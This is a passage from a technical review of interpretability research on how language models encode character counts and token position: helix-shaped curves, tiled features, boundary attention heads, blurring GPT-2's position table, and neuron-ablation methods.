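The researchers also produced ringing without PCA. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling curve with two rings of raised similarity around each point. Narrowing the zone of attraction made the curve bend more and strengthened the ringing. In Claude, the similarity peaks also become narrower and the ripples higher over the first four layers, as expected if those layers make the count more precise.

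The paper cites GPT-2's position helix as one of the earliest observations of ringing. In its account, training favours similar vectors for nearby positions and different vectors for distant ones, and the periodic similarity is a by-product of using few dimensions. That would explain the stripes even if the wave itself doesn't help the model. However, similarity rises only to 0.2 in the five-dimensional example, while on a helix it returns almost to 1 after a full turn. GPT-2's strong oscillations look more like the helix, and the paper doesn't test how they arose.

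### Are the features and the curve one object?

The researchers argue that the ten features and the curve describe the same representation. The activities of the two active features locate a point on the curve between their directions, and any point on the curve determines how active each feature is. The two descriptions differ only by the features' reconstruction error.

Computations also have two descriptions. When an attention head compares the character count with the line width, one description lists how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, which takes 100 numbers if there are ten features of each kind. The other is that the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other curve. The paper calls the extra work of the longer description a complexity tax. The longer description is still useful, however. The researchers made little progress when they first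 looked for the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, partly because they were looking for the wrong variables. Studying the features led them to the right variables, and then to the curves.

This equivalence doesn't mean that the ranges are units of the model. A few features could instead act as coordinates for the whole curve, as in the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues. For the character count, six such directions would cover nearly all the variance of the averages and describe the same curve without dividing it into ranges.

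Some evidence suggests that the ranges aren't arbitrary, though. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, whereas Michaud and colleagues found that larger SAEs divide an artificial circle ever more finely. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the start of the line anchors the ranges, which would explain why they don't shift from one dictionary to another. A circle has no such starting point. Some features did split, but by line width. For example, three features were active over roughly the same range of counts, one at all widths, one mainly in wide lines and one near the end of the line. The stable ranges show that something about the model's activations favours these divisions, but not that later layers treat each range as a unit.

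### Attention heads that tile the distance to the end of the line

The same study found tiling in the model's own components. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the character count, available at the current token, with the line width, available at earlier line-break tokens. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, each count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

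The first boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining in the line, so later layers couldn't tell those cases apart from its output alone. The model uses sets of about three heads whose responses peak at different, overlapping distances from the limit. Each head's output varies roughly along one dimension, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. The tiles and the smooth curve are therefore parts of one mechanism. A sparsity penalty can't have created this tiling, because attention heads are components of the model itself.

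Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one from the middle onward and one at the very end. The heads also work when the prompt only implies the length. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of strings of 30 to 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24. The model then tended to end the next string near the shorter length. The vectors for target length and current position lie on similar curves that line up in the heads, as in Claude. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so the paper extends the result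 to another model but isn't fully independent.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the Claude study on open models. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and recorded how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. It also fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break, which the paper sometimes calls token position. R² is the share of the variation in this count that the probe explains.

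| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth curve like Claude's. T-Tech also found SAE features with hill-shaped tuning curves in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The 20 features that vary most with the character count have peaks that cover almost the whole line, and the space spanned by those features contains most of the curve.

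T-Tech's results differ from the Claude study's in two ways. In the open models, the probe never did best in the first two layers, whereas in Claude it already reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Three components also hold nearly all the variance in most of the open models, and the next three show a less consistent pattern than in Claude. These differences may be partly due to the datasets, since T-Tech used a single line width and the Claude study used many.

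The probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Probes on the two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but the larger model predicts line breaks far more often. A model may represent the character count without being able to infer the line width or use the comparison between the two.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides a second reproduction, on Llama-3.1-8B. Its probe also does best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three components account for 96.8% of the variance of the averages at that layer. At a line width of 150, deleting those three directions raised the average error in the position of the line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had no effect.

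In both reproductions, the curve in Llama has a fitted period of about 155 characters, close to the measured range of 150. The curve therefore makes only about one turn, which is weak evidence of a repeating code because PCA can bend any smooth path into something like an arc. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve didn't make a second turn in the three dimensions they examined, and the share of variation that an ideal helix explains fell from 69% to 18%. "Helix" is a reasonable description of the shape within ordinary line lengths, but the results aren't evidence of a wave that continues beyond them.

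### Cleaning up the helix barely helps

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner helix would make Llama better at breaking lines. They trained a LoRA, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, only to move the layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without using the correct next tokens. For line widths of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the text, with a LoRA of the same size, reduced it to 4.6.

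A second experiment complicates this apparently strong support for the helix. When the researchers copied just the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, about a tenth of the improvement. Copying the coordinates from the model with ordinary training gave the same result.

They next found the directions along which the original activations and those of the helix-trained model differed most. Copying 16 of these directions at layer 5 raised the error to 16.1 characters, and copying 64 left it almost unchanged at 13.6. Copying 1,024, a quarter of the total, reduced the error to 9.3, which recovers 68% of the improvement. In layers 14 to 20, copying only 64 directions gave about the same result. So training towards the helix also changed other parts of the representation, and later layers turned those changes into a more compact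 signal. The model may have become better at inferring the line width. The original model's average error was 32.9 characters when it had only one to three earlier lines to go by, and a shortage of examples should affect the width estimate more than the count.

The choice of coordinates matters too. Todd and colleagues defined the helix with three probes that predict the count and its sine and cosine. Deleting those three directions had little effect at widths up to 150, although deleting the top three PCA directions tripled the error. Evidently, a researcher can read the count from the probe directions, but the model depends on them much less than on the PCA directions. The copying experiment is therefore evidence against this particular helix as a complete account of the code, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the smooth curve.

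The shape of the target also made only a modest difference. Training the model so that a probe could read the correct count along one direction reduced the error to 7.9, close to the helix's 7.3. Training the model towards a helix in a random subspace reduced the error to 10.6. Most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count in suitable directions, and only a small part from the helix's curl.

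### Which other variables have tiles?

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, an ICML workshop paper, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar codes in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They tested bracket depth, indentation in Python code, row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. They conclude that tiles along a simple curve appear when the model can read the variable from the token itself, which they say is true of bracket depth and table columns. When the model has to combine information from several positions, as for indentation and table rows, the curve needs more dimensions. They found no orderly curve for order of magnitude.

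If this rule held, it would suggest tiles for token position in GPT-2, where each position comes with its own vector. But the evidence for it is weak. A closing bracket can occur at any depth, so a model must track earlier brackets to know the current depth. The average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the curve mainly separates depth 0 from the rest. A probe for bracket depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data.

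The feature counts don't follow the rule consistently either. Bassi and Tomar call a feature selective if its highest average activity is more than three times its mean. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the top 20 features for bracket depth are selective, more than for the other variables. In the larger one, only 9 are, against 10 each for table rows and number size. They give no counts for table columns, and there were no SAEs for Qwen. Character count itself is a counterexample, because it depends on every character since the last line break but has the clearest tiles.

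### What carries over to token position

The geometry carries over to token position because it doesn't depend on which variable is encoded. A smooth curve and a set of ranges can describe the same token-position vectors, as they do at the input to GPT-2's first layer. Periodic similarity can come from compressing local similarities into a few dimensions, so it doesn't by itself show that a model uses waves to represent position. The warning about probes also applies, since a clean position curve may include directions that later layers hardly use.

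The findings on character counting apply much less to how a token-position code forms. GPT-2 has a clear helix for token position but is the weakest model in T-Tech's comparison at counting characters, so having a code for token position doesn't give a model one for character count. Inserted text can also disrupt the character count. In Claude, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew some heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Inserted text can't change GPT-2's position embeddings, because the model adds the same vector at position 300 whatever the text is.

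Models without a position table are a closer comparison because they have to compute absolute position. Claude's counting heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a few tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the line break indicates its distance, much as attention to the start marker indicates position in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues. Different heads make this switch at different distances, and five of them together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. But a line of 150 characters has only about 33 tokens, while token positions run into the thousands. It is unclear whether a few heads could cover that range with useful precision.

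The results also provide little evidence about position neurons. Attention heads affect Claude's character count about four times as much as MLPs do, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their account of how the count forms. The ten ranges they found are those of dictionary features, and attention heads do the tiling inside the model. Neither result shows whether single MLP neurons tile the count, as ten neurons in OPT-125M do for token position.

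## Which position information do models use?

The 1,024 rows of GPT-2 small's position table all differ, so a decoder could identify any position exactly from its row. To test whether the model needs that much detail, researchers can change the position information.

### Blurring GPT-2's position table

Yedidia ran such a test by dividing the table into groups of neighbouring rows and replacing each row with its group's average. With groups of 5, positions 300 to 304 all get the same vector. The middle column shows how far the averaging moves a row along an ideal helix with two turns over 1,024 positions.

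| Group size | Largest shift along the helix | Effect on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 positions (1.4°) | Output almost unchanged |
| 10 | 4.5 positions (3°) | Output almost unchanged |
| 20 | 9.5 positions (7°) | Output almost unchanged |
| 50 to 100 | 24.5 to 49.5 positions (17° to 35°) | Performance starts to break down |

One prompt contained a series of requests to repeat a string exactly, and the last string was "apple orange". The model gave more than 99% probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word of the reply, and an equally high probability to "orange" when Yedidia reversed the two words. Both results held with the blurred table, even though neighbouring words usually shared a position vector.

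Copying a phrase requires knowing which word followed which. Previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, help provide this information. Yedidia examined the three main ones in GPT-2 small: L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting both from 0). Their attention patterns hardly changed with groups of 10.

Blurring also removes most of the rapid variation from one row to the next, so the small components outside the helix don't seem necessary for telling neighbouring tokens apart. But the evidence consists of example prompts and attention plots, so a small rise in average prediction error could have gone unnoticed.

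### The mask restores the order

If ten tokens share a position vector, the model must get their order from somewhere else, and the causal mask can provide it. Suppose a first-layer head averages over all tokens so far. Later tokens in the group then average over more tokens than earlier ones. If the position vectors go around a circle twice over 1,024 positions, and we ignore the words, the average at position 300 moves with each new token by about a third of the original distance between neighbouring rows. The next layer therefore receives a different vector at each position, even with the blurred table.

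To test whether later heads depend on such signals, Yedidia kept the original table but stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11. However, those layers also contain the previous-token heads L2H2 and L3H3, so L4H11 could have been missing either the broad averages or the output of those heads.

Yedidia measured position vectors inside the network by feeding in one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the mean over positions. The vectors were almost the same whichever token was repeated. At layer 2, they form a different helix from the one in the position embedding table, although the two helices occupy nearly the same three-dimensional space. Averaging the layer's vectors in groups of 10 just before L2H2 badly disrupted that head, but doing the same just before L4H11 had little effect. So L2H2 depends on fine differences in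 position, which it gets from a helix that earlier layers have modified. L4H11 seems to combine the outputs of L2H2 and at least five other early previous-token heads.

Yedidia also proposes how L2H2 finds the previous token. A query could point at that token's place on the helix, but on such a slow wave neighbouring tokens would score nearly as high. L2H2 instead seems to use a query that points along the curve, where the score rises steadily with position. For a token at position s and a query from position t, the two kinds of score are proportional to

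cos ω(s − t + 1) and sin ω(s − t).

With two turns per 1,024 tokens, moving one token from the target changes the second score about 160 times as much as the first.

The second score is higher for later tokens, but the mask removes every token after the current one. L2H2 also gives a lower score to tokens that resemble the current token, including the current token itself, so the previous token gets the highest score. These heads make mistakes when the same token appears twice in a row because the previous token then gets a lower score too.

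This method needs much smaller weights. For the token two positions back to get a third as much attention as the previous token, the wave in the scores needs a height of about 90, compared with 14,600 for a query that points at the target. If attention keeps falling by two-thirds with each further step back, the previous token gets twice as much as all earlier tokens combined. Yedidia reports roughly this ratio for L2H2 and L3H3. The method also depends on a gradual slope, and on/off ranges have no slope within each range.

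One commenter was surprised by the result and asked for plots of the first two layers. Yedidia published plots for all 144 heads and, after a quick look, thought that blurring the table made little difference to most of them but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7. The commenter was still surprised that the first two layers used the position embeddings so little, and suggested that L1H4, which attends fairly evenly, might provide input to L2H2.

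The test is weak evidence about position neurons. If a neuron is active across a range of 100 positions, groups of 10 would move each edge by at most about five positions and leave most of the range intact. GPT-2 could therefore use broad ranges and still pass the test.

### Starting a sentence at position 100

Blurring keeps every token near its original place on the curve. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* applies a harsher test by moving whole sentences along the table. With a shift of 100, the first word gets the vector for position 101, the second the vector for 102, and so on. The distances between words stay the same, so a model that used only distance would behave as before.

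All the models did badly when the researchers shifted the position of every token. Results improved when they left the first special token in its usual place and put an end-of-sentence marker before the sentence, so they made both changes in the main experiments. The losses they report remained after these corrections.

The first experiment tested whether models assign lower perplexity to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. GPT-2, OPT and the encoder-decoder model BART became much worse at this as the shift grew, while RoBERTa was largely unaffected. In GPT-2, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. The 350-million-parameter OPT model was less affected than a GPT-2 model of similar size.

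The researchers also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, shifting the positions sharply reduced accuracy on five of the six. With five examples, the drops were smaller but still ranged from 2% to 40%. Accuracy on the sixth task, recognising paraphrases, was fairly stable. The effect was erratic. The 30-billion-parameter model did best on the paraphrase task at a shift of 300, and some prompts worked better at a shift of 1,000 than at zero.

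Fine-tuning didn't remove the dependence. Models fine-tuned at one shift did worse at others. Even when the shift was the same in training and testing, a shift of 100 or more gave worse results than none. However, the three datasets were small, and the researchers chose them to limit changes to the position embeddings.

Absolute position clearly affects what these models do, but shifting positions may hurt performance because it creates conflicting signals. During training, a token at position 300 always has 300 tokens before it. If the sixth word of a shifted sentence gets the vector for position 300, that vector indicates a place far into the text, but the causal mask limits attention to the word itself and the few tokens before it. The researchers suggest that this kind of mismatch is the likely reason GPT-2 and OPT do especially badly. RoBERTa has no causal mask and so gets no conflicting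 signal, which may explain its robustness, although its training task also differs from that of GPT-2 and OPT.

Filling the gap with unrelated text could test this explanation, because the table and the mask would agree again. The researchers avoided earlier text because it can itself influence the predictions, but averaging over many different fillers would reduce that problem. If most of the damage disappeared, the conflict between the table and the mask would be its main cause.

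Shifts reduced the performance of larger OPT models more than that of smaller ones. This is evidence against the suggestion by Voita and colleagues that stronger models abstract away from absolute position. It isn't decisive, because a more accurate model can lose more accuracy before it reaches chance. On a task with two choices, that is 30 percentage points for a model that starts at 80%, but only 10 for one that starts at 60%. Still, the larger models are evidently sensitive to where a sentence starts, even though they lack oscillatory neurons.

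### Swapping positions in a rotary model

Rotary models have no position table to blur or shift. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) edited stored activations to test how such models use position. They gave the models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", recorded the vectors for those words at every layer, changed some of them, and asked questions about the family.

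After reading a text about a family, a model might keep only an ordered list of words and work out the relationships when asked a question. Alternatively, its stored vectors might already contain each person's role in the family.

One experiment replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a matching text about another family. The models then answered as if Carol were Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve seems to have taken over Beth's role. Read as a list, the edited text would be "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't make Carol Eve's daughter. Every model that could do the original task gave similar results.

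A rotary model could get the order of the names from the rotations of the stored keys or from a learned position code within the stored vectors. Qin and colleagues tested these signals directly in two further experiments by reversing one signal at a time.

| Stored text | Order given by the rotations | Order given by any learned code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice, Beth | Alice, Beth |
| Vectors exchanged | Beth, Alice | Alice, Beth |
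| Names recorded at each other's positions | Alice, Beth | Beth, Alice |

The first test swapped the stored vectors of the first "Alice" and the first "Beth". The model rotates each key according to its current position, so the names' rotations were swapped too. If the model used these rotations to work out who was whose mother, its answers should have reversed, but they hardly changed.

For the second test, they recorded vectors for the same text with different numbers of extra spaces before it. In their example, "Alice" is normally at position 131 and "Beth" at 134. They replaced Alice's vectors with ones recorded when her name was at 134, and Beth's with ones recorded at 131. This swapped any learned position codes, but both names stayed in their usual places and so kept their usual rotations. Again the answers hardly changed.

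Qin and colleagues show the results of both tests for Gemma-3-27B, with 50 trials per condition. The results rule out the hypotheses that this model uses rotations alone, or learned codes alone, to determine who is whose mother when the question arrives. They don't show that position is irrelevant, because the model needed word order when it first read the text, and the exchanges came only after that, when each vector could already contain the person's role.

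A smaller limitation is that each test reverses one signal and leaves the other intact, so a model that could fall back on the intact signal might pass both. If the learned code changes slowly, the codes for positions 131 and 134 may also be nearly identical, so exchanging them would have little effect. A stronger test would reverse both signals together and place the names about 100 tokens apart.

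### Silencing position neurons

A non-exhaustive search found no study that silences position neurons, either singly or as a covering set, and measures the effect on predictions. The interventions on character counts in Claude and Llama acted on whole subspaces or attention heads rather than on position neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tested universal neurons, which recur across separately trained models. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions more than zeroing the other neurons did, and the early layers seemed particularly important. Some universal neurons respond to position, but the experiment zeroed all kinds together, so position neurons may have contributed little to the effect.

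*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) silenced the 100 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that most influenced spelling at each character position in a word. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first two characters and more substantially from the third onward. These neurons matter for spelling, but they relate to a letter's position in a word rather than a token's position in the text, and the study selected them for their influence on spelling.

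Even a direct ablation of a position neuron would be hard to interpret, partly because the neurons' ranges overlap. In the example of ten neurons around a circle with a threshold of 0.8, the other nine still cover every position when one is silenced, so the ablation may hardly affect a later layer that uses only on/off states. But at the centre of the silenced neuron's range, its neighbours provide only 8% of the ten neurons' usual total activity, so a layer that depends on the strength of the signal would lose most of it.

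Silencing all ten removes this overlap but creates a state that never occurs normally, since a covering set always has at least one neuron on. Later layers might perform worse because the input is unfamiliar, even if they don't use these neurons to determine position. Predictions could also stay accurate, because the residual stream still contains the position embeddings and later attention layers can derive position from the mask. A small effect would then show that the model can predict well without the ten neurons, but not that it doesn't normally use them.

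Yedidia had a similar problem with L4H11. Changing where this head attended had little effect on the predicted word, possibly because later layers also used the earlier previous-token heads. The effect became clear only when Yedidia also doubled the head's output. In a prompt where "turtle" should follow "ninja", making both changes lowered the probability of "turtle" from 99% to 26% and raised that of "pirate" to 65%.

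The effect of ablating a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared zero, the neuron's mean, a value from another input, and the neuron's most common value. Values from another input usually did the most damage, but the least damaging replacement depended on the model and the conditions.

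A position neuron in OPT normally has a value of zero at positions outside its range. Setting it to zero therefore gives later layers false information within its range and changes nothing elsewhere. Replacing its activity with a mean can fail entirely. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean separately for each token position, which is sensible when studying other components. But if a neuron's activity depends only on position, it already equals that mean everywhere, so the ablation would change nothing.

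In other settings too, a lack of damage after ablation is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the ablated units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) studied entries of the model's word representations rather than MLP neurons. In most of its tests, about 400 of these units in layer 2 could be set to zero without raising the error rate. For Spanish grammatical gender, zeroing 50 selected units produced errors in only 1% of cases, while shifting the same number of units towards the values for another gender produced errors in 49%.

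The equivalent for position would be to give the ten neurons at position 300 the activities they normally have at position 400. Later layers would then receive only combinations of activities that they have received before. If those layers use the neurons, their attention and the model's predictions should shift towards what is normal at position 400. Comparing this with equally large changes to other neurons in the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to position.

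A researcher could look for backup signals by repeating the exchange after making the same change to the position curve in the residual stream. Suppose changing either the neurons or the curve alone raises the loss by 0.01, but changing both raises it by 0.5. The model would then be using either signal to compensate for the other, which neither change alone could reveal.
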